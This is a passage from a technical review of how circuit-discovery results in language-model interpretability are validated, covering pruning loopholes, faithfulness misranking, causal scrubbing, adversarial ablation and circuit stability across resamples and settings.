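The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't be relying mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times, changing only the starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit met the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule predicts.

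The full model did a little better on opposite-gender prompts, at 89%, so the second rule might contribute slightly there, but a circuit containing only that rule misses most of what the model does. Two researchers using the same settings could also publish circuits that make opposite predictions about new prompts. Drori used one set of tuned settings for all 100 runs, so other settings might produce the wrong rule more or less often.

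### The effect of rescaling

Part of the problem is the normalisation loophole described earlier, in which pruning shrinks the residual stream and layer normalisation then scales up the few remaining contributions. Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in the pruned models. To close the loophole, he ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers that layer normalisation divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger.

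Freezing the scales didn't reliably produce the right mechanism. On same-gender prompts, the circuits extracted with frozen scales did better than the earlier ones in the larger of two sparse models (3,072 residual channels) but worse in the smaller one (1,024). Drori was surprised by this and suspects that the tuned settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other. He still thinks freezing is the right choice in principle, which seems reasonable because it closes a known loophole.

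He may have made these faults worse by setting removed nodes to zero, which he did because it usually gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used averages instead. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. Because the methods differ, his results don't show how often the circuits published by Gao and colleagues have the same faults. Their bracket-counting circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

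Drori limits his criticism to the pruning algorithm. The fault he found there doesn't show that training with sparse weights is a bad idea. Sparse models might still have smaller circuits with a stricter pruning method, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Searching harder leads to better circuits only if good circuits score higher than bad ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

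They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, then measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 new prompts after replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. On three of four tasks, reproducing the behaviour meant giving the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. On the task of choosing a later year, any later year counted. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence does worse on the new prompts.

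The candidates came from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over edges. Each method ran 30 times per task. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on the four tasks in pretrained language models, for each kind of replacement value in the faithfulness test.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
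| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A random score would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so the figures for averages and zeros are poor. The figures in the first column, from 13% to 24%, are less alarming than they look, because the worse circuit in a misranked pair was only one or two percentage points worse on average, or one or two prompts in 100. The comparison included pairs however small the gap between them, so some of these misrankings are probably noise.

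The losses were larger in other cases. Among misranked Edge-SP pairs with zeros, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was nearly 12 points worse on average. Geng and colleagues also made candidates by swapping components in and out of published circuits, which removes the discovery method from the experiment. On the task of choosing a later year, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with values from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros, and the circuits with better faithfulness scores were about 26 points worse. Changing the metric from KL divergence to a difference in logits or probabilities didn't fix the problem.

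Their explanation is that ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit runs. A circuit may score better because it works well with the replacement values rather than because it is closer to the model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point and restored some of the full model's own signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough.

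This is good evidence that replacement values contribute to the problem. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the restored signals may have supplied information that the circuit couldn't compute. Geng and colleagues therefore offer restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new score. They also acknowledge that they measure behaviour only by outputs, so the better circuit in a pair may not have the right mechanism.

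### Causal scrubbing

A more direct way to test a mechanism is to state what each node represents and then swap values that should be equivalent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into an algorithm. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple graph and matches each node to a part of the model.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and must output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results, and node C is irrelevant.

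On the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows node A to take its value from the input (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and node C to take its value from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing the inputs at random. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

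Ordinary ablation would test only the claim about C. It would leave A unchanged because A belongs to the circuit, even if A's output depended on the size of the first number. Causal scrubbing would catch this mistake if later nodes used the size, because replacing 5 with 8 would change the result.

Redwood Research prefers to replace a node's value with its value on another input, rather than with zero or an average, because researchers who call a node unimportant usually mean that its value carries no relevant information about the particular input, and rarely that the node is unused. A value from a random input keeps the node's normal range and variation but removes any connection with the right answer.

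Causal scrubbing is a difficult standard to meet, and Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully meet it. The circuits had much more trouble working when supposedly irrelevant nodes were replaced with random values from the training text than when they were replaced with averages. Swapping supposedly equivalent values inside the circuit worked for some tasks but not for others. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

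The algorithm can also miss mistakes because it checks which inputs a node treats as equivalent, but not what the node's values mean. A node that detects numbers greater than 3 and one that detects numbers of 3 or less divide the inputs into the same two groups, so the test can't distinguish those descriptions. If the test compares only average losses, a hypothesis can also look perfect when it makes the loss too high on one prompt and too low on another, because the errors cancel out. Comparing the losses on each prompt separately fixes this.

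A full version of the test also takes a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments for this reason. Someone also has to write a hypothesis about every important node, which is much more work than running a pruning algorithm.

### Random and adversarial ablation

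Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components, suggests a stricter test that doesn't require a description of each node. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) is based on the principle that if components are unimportant on a prompt, removing any or all of them, fully or partly, shouldn't change the output.

Ordinary ablation tests only one of these cases, the one where every node outside the circuit is removed, so a pruning algorithm can find a set of nodes that happens to work when all the others are missing. It is much harder to find a set that works by accident if any mixture of the others might be restored. The rescaling loophole also becomes less useful, because the residual stream stays closer to its normal size when many of the other nodes are present.

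There are too many mixtures to test them all. If a circuit leaves out 1,000 nodes, there are 2^1000 ways to choose which of them to restore, even if none are partially restored. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore samples mixtures at random during training, but random samples can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails only when ten particular nodes are present and ten others are absent, a random sample has about a one in a million chance of finding the failure.

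VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searches for the mixtures that do the most damage. It requires every set of components that includes the important ones to be sufficient. If two prompts need different components, the two sets combined must therefore work for both prompts. Circuits found by ordinary ablation may not combine this way, because adding the second circuit might upset a balance that the first depends on.

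The adversary needs limits, because it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. One safeguard is to make it choose a single mixture for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't fit the noise in each one. Setting these limits takes judgement, and a circuit that passes against one adversary might fail against a stronger one. The main test of VPD so far is on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD also decomposes weights instead of pruning nodes, so this test doesn't yet show what adversarial pruning would do to Gao and colleagues' circuits.

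### New prompts and the model's mistakes

Testing a circuit on new prompts is much simpler, provided the prompts differ in a way that separates the possible mechanisms. A few same-gender prompts revealed the problem in Drori's circuits, which more opposite-gender prompts would not have done. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly points out that a circuit may match the model on a single prompt while computing a very different function. Adding correct edges can even worsen the match on one prompt while bringing the circuit's overall function closer to the model's.

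*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) recommends looking for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the model, instead of relying on the average difference. It applies this method to three published circuits, including the one for the Mary and John task. Researchers can use the worst prompts to find what a circuit is missing, but the search can't find failures on prompts outside the set searched.

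Another good test is to compare the circuit with the model on inputs the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often circuits for the Mary and John task choose the same name as GPT-2 small. The table gives the results with averages as replacement values.

| Circuit | Size | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
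|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on this task that a circuit's average agreement with the model can hide its failure to reproduce them. In one set of 26,000 prompts, the model chose the wrong name on 225. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors.

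A circuit can reproduce a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones even when wrong answers are common in the examples used to find it. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 gave wrong answers to 38% of those examples, yet the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small disturbance can change the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close to a tie, several gaps on the science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gaps on the Mary and John task remained.

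On new prompts, adding 63 combinations of head and token position to Wang and colleagues' circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement with the model's right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The additions did better than random ones of the same kind, which suggests that the original circuit left out parts that influence the model's choice.

Matching errors doesn't prove a mechanism either. Some of the other changes Zhang and colleagues tried also raised agreement on errors, but shifting the output towards the wrong name raised it at least as much. They describe reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

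### Controls for the search itself

If the search can find an equally small circuit for any task, a circuit's small size is no evidence that pruning used structure the model already had. Drori's nonsense task is a control for this. If the real task needs 10 nodes and the nonsense task needs 30, the difference is some evidence that pruning used existing structure.

The control is hard to interpret between those extremes because nobody knows how large the difference should be. The result also depends on the nonsense task. Drori's version still requires the circuit to detect the gender of a name, which the model can do, and makes only the answers meaningless. A task unrelated to anything the model represents would probably need a larger circuit, which would make the real circuit look better by comparison.

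Comparing a circuit with random ones is an easier control to run, but a weaker one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100, which shows that the selected edges matter more than arbitrary ones. The comparison doesn't address the danger in Drori's results, because a pruning algorithm can search far more than 100 combinations and keep the best.

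A fairer comparison would run the same algorithm on an untrained model. Researchers have done this with image classifiers and found that a well-chosen mask can make a network perform well even when all its weights are random.

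## Testing whether the same circuit is found again

Another way to check a search is to repeat it with a different sample of prompts, a different random seed or slightly different settings. If the first circuit describes how the model performs the task, the search should find it again. In practice, the second circuit is often quite different, either because the search is noisy or because the model contains several circuits that do the same job.

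### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two 200-edge circuits that share 100 edges have 300 distinct edges, so they score 100/300, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. They would have to share 178 edges to score 0.8.

The index is also lower when the circuits differ in size. A 10-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.05. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 share about one edge on average and score 0.003, so almost any real circuit scores above chance.

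Much of the disagreement between two circuits can come from edges that score close to the cutoff. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 200 edges. Of these, 100 score far above the cutoff, and the other 100 come from a group of 400 edges with nearly equal scores. If small errors decide which of the 400 are kept, each has a 25% chance of being kept in a given run, and two runs will have about 25 of them in common. The two circuits then share about 125 of the 275 edges that appear in at least one of them, a Jaccard index of 0.45.

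### Changing the sample of prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first scored every edge of GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, partly because EAP gave lower means.

An edge can matter more on some prompts than on others, so variation between prompts isn't necessarily an error. Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of this variation. But if the standard deviation of an edge's importance equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean, enough to move a borderline edge across the cutoff.

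Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits changed by running EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, as well as on newly generated datasets and reworded prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. "Years" is the task of choosing a later year, "Names" is the Mary and John task, and "Agreement" is subject–verb agreement.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
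|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
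| Published average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small mean little, because its circuits for the agreement task had only one edge. The bootstrap average falls to 0.43 without that task, which has no results for reworded prompts.

Bootstrap samples gave much less stable circuits than new datasets, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. Circuit quality also differed between the two experiments. On the names task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% in the other. The underlying datasets probably differed in some other way, so the table doesn't show that resampling is inherently worse than rewording. Still, the results show that circuits can change a lot from one dataset to the next.

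### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the years task, the most typical of the seven circuits had 28 edges and came from EAP-IG, with scores summed over prompts and averages used as replacement values.

Switching to replacement values from corrupted prompts gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571 (16/28), so all 16 edges were also in the larger, 28-edge circuit. Also switching from the sum of the scores to their median gave a 10-edge circuit with an index of 0.086, because the two circuits shared only 3 of 35 distinct edges. In this case, the switch from sum to median caused most of the drop in the index.

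The three circuits were nearly disjoint, and all disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the model has several good circuits for the task, because circuits too weak to change the output would also have matching error rates. On the names task, five circuits with between 3 and 12 edges all disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and they may have been too small to affect the output at all. Comparing them with an empty circuit would show whether they do anything.

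Mahale (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model the same way in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. He preregistered a plan to vary seven choices on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the faithfulness metric, the threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. One objective crashed in the software library. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

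The median pair of these circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Differences in size could account for most of that result. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and we calculate from the published counts that in 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs could not score above 0.04 even if one circuit contained the other. The median is therefore weak evidence of how well circuits of the same size agree.

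Mahale's other comparison accounts for circuit size better. He converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late ones. When he compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of matching size.

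Ignoring circuit size would have reversed this comparison, with 73% disagreement for real circuits and 68% for random ones. A random circuit of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so all random circuits that large lead to the same statement. For the same reason, the real circuits were more consistent than random ones only up to 200 edges, and less consistent between 500 and 2,000.

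No single choice was responsible for most of the disagreement. Holding the faithfulness metric constant helped most, but it only reduced the 73% to 59%. Holding the seed constant, which in this study selects the prompts, made almost no difference. The study is thorough but covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it.

### Changing the wording

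Conductance-based scores (CEAP) reduce some of the variation between samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits are also no less faithful, so this consistency doesn't come from choosing the same useless edges every time.

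The researchers tested each sentence template separately because the models turned out to use different edges for differently worded prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

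Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 for reworded prompts, which seems to contradict this, but they averaged scores over a whole dataset, and that can hide differences between templates. Suppose templates A and B rely on separate sets of edges, and each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. If half the prompts use each template, every edge averages 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.3 keeps them all. Rewording every prompt would leave the circuit unchanged as long as the new dataset had a similar mixture. If template A made up 80% of the prompts, B's edges would average 0.2 and be removed.

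*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That is a reasonable worry if you want to control a model by editing a circuit. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. However, circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, so low overlap between the circuits for different templates is not enough to show that the model uses a separate algorithm for each.

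The weight-sparse code models that Gao and colleagues trained still used different circuits for different templates, although sparse training might have forced them to reuse one. The paper tested these models on two tasks: choosing a single or double quote, and choosing between "else" and "elif". Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between the two tasks, so the sparser models may simply have been using the same neurons for unrelated purposes. Having fewer usable connections would also raise overlap by chance.

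### Bad scores on single prompts

A circuit's faithfulness can also vary greatly from prompt to prompt, even when each prompt has its own circuit. The paper measures this with unfaithfulness, the distance of normalised faithfulness from the ideal value of 1. For one agreement prompt, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but a larger circuit reached about 80.

The main cause is a small denominator, which also produced some of the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found. Suppose the model's output changes by 0.02 between the corrupted and clean versions of one prompt, and the circuit's output changes by 0.42. The gap is 0.40, so the unfaithfulness is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. On another prompt, the model's output changes by 8 and the circuit's by 6. The gap is 2, five times as large, but the unfaithfulness is only 2 / 8 = 0.25. In the experiments, the worst scores also usually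 came from prompts where the model's own change was close to zero, and the actual gaps on those prompts tended to be small.

The weak edges outside the circuit also make up a larger share of the total absolute score on these prompts. When the model responds less strongly, the scores of its strongest edges shrink a lot, while those of its weakest edges hardly change. For example, if the strong edges' total absolute score falls from 9 to 1 while the weak edges' total stays at 1, the share included in a circuit of the strong edges falls from 90% to 50%.

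The paper calls this variation largely benign, and a score of 20 indeed doesn't mean a huge error in the output. But when the model is almost undecided between two answers, even a small error can change its choice, so the weak edges may matter most on these prompts.

### Keeping only the stable parts

One way to handle unstable circuits is to discard the parts that change between runs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a discovery method 1,000 times, deleting each example in the dataset with probability p before each run, and counts how often the method selects each node or edge. With a threshold τ of 0.9, an edge is included if the method selects it in clearly more than 90% of runs, and excluded if the method rejects it in clearly more than 90%. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

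This procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every decision to include or exclude an edge would stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, r is 50.

Fifty is surprisingly high for the language experiments, whose datasets had only 100 prompts. It is possible because each run deletes 99% of the prompts, leaving one on average. The final circuit is therefore close to a vote among single-prompt circuits, and it keeps only the edges that nearly all of them share.

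Anani and colleagues tested the procedure mostly on image classifiers. When they searched again using unusual images of the same objects, the new certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did. They report that certified circuits also converge across random seeds. In GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to find circuits, certified circuits got every answer right with 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary ones. The certified circuit for choosing a later year had about 325 edges, but the one for the Mary and John task had about 4,200.

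The guarantee covers only changes to the data, so it doesn't apply if a researcher switches from summed scores to medians. It doesn't ensure that the circuit is correct, because the procedure will certify a wrong edge if EAP-IG picks it on every sample. Abstaining could also remove borderline edges that are important in combination, as Nikankin and colleagues' bootstrap filter may have done.

### Noise or several circuits

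Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data couldn't single out one circuit. They measured only instability, which they acknowledge could come from small samples and rough approximations. Non-identifiability does occur in small networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and other colleagues had earlier listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logic functions and found many that made no errors.

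The same paper offers the best evidence that larger models can have several circuits for one job. It applied ACDC to a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control mixture, and the search was run three times for each. Overlap between runs on the same band averaged 0.79 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Overlap between bands was just 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

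Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits were useful on the other bands too. Adding them to the edges common to all bands helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands showed that the model represents rare and common tokens interchangeably.

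To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different circuits with different functions, which makes the main result much more convincing. That result still concerns a simple copying task, and the circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common tokens were only 72% accurate on rare ones, perhaps because those circuits were smaller.

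Mahale argues that the circuits in his study were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60% of the time, but almost all of that agreement was due to chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). However, the least accurate circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is about chance, so they aren't evidence of how many different circuits can do the task. His larger circuits are better evidence because their accuracy reached 95% and kappa stayed below 0.05. They seem to have made their few mistakes on different prompts.

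Both explanations are probably right in different cases. Sampling noise must cause some of the variation in averaged scores, but ACDC can return either of two backup edges even with perfect data. More prompts would reduce the noise, but agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the circuit is unique. If ACDC always tests the two edges of min(1, a + b) in the same order, every run will return the same circuit, with a Jaccard index of 1, and miss an equally good one.

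A better test is to remove the disputed edges from the full model, first separately and then together, much as Chen and colleagues did with OR gates. Removing edges that back each other up does damage only when both are gone, while removing edges that were selected by chance does no damage in either case. How often the edges appear together also helps distinguish these cases. Suppose edges a and b each appear in half of 100 circuits. They should appear together in about 25 if small errors select them independently, but almost never if they replace each other.

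Researchers can also try each circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. Two circuits may both be valid if they still match the model on these prompts, but at least one is wrong if they make opposite predictions, as circuits from many of Drori's 100 pruning runs did.

### What to report about stability

An average Jaccard index isn't enough by itself, because it can be the same whether or not a method finds a reliable core of edges. In the earlier example, 100 edges appeared in every circuit and 400 in a quarter of them, giving an index of 0.45. A method that chose from 320 edges, each with a 62.5% chance of selection, would also produce 200-edge circuits with an index of 0.45, but it wouldn't select any edge every time.

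Méloux and colleagues published how often edges appeared in the circuits found for one task, in which GPT-2 small chooses a later year. The 330 circuits, found with varied settings, together included only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and 94 of those appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Their list shows four edges in more than 80%, although the accompanying text gives the number as seven. A few edges seem to recur in most circuits, and many more appear only in some.

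A researcher could use the following routine for a new circuit:

1. Repeat the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. This takes little extra computing for methods that average scores over prompts, because the researcher can score each prompt once and reuse the results. With such reuse, 1,000 samples took Anani and colleagues only 2.4 times as long as a single run on an image classifier.
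2. If the method involves randomness, as mask training does, repeat it with different seeds on the same data. Otherwise, it is impossible to tell variation in the search from variation in the prompts.
3. Compare circuits of equal size, and report the size. If the sizes have to differ, also report how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.
4. Publish how often each edge appears, and mark the frequent ones in the diagram. A circuit made of the edges that appear in most runs is a sensible summary. On the copying task, it was about five percentage points more accurate than circuits from single runs.
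5. Compare the overlap with that of random circuits of the same size. Beating them is a low bar, so an index of 0.04 can be far above chance and still describe two mostly different circuits.
6. Repeat the search with at least one other reasonable choice of scoring method, replacement value and template, and test every resulting circuit on the same new prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 across bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75, while replacing 22 edges in a 200-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.8.
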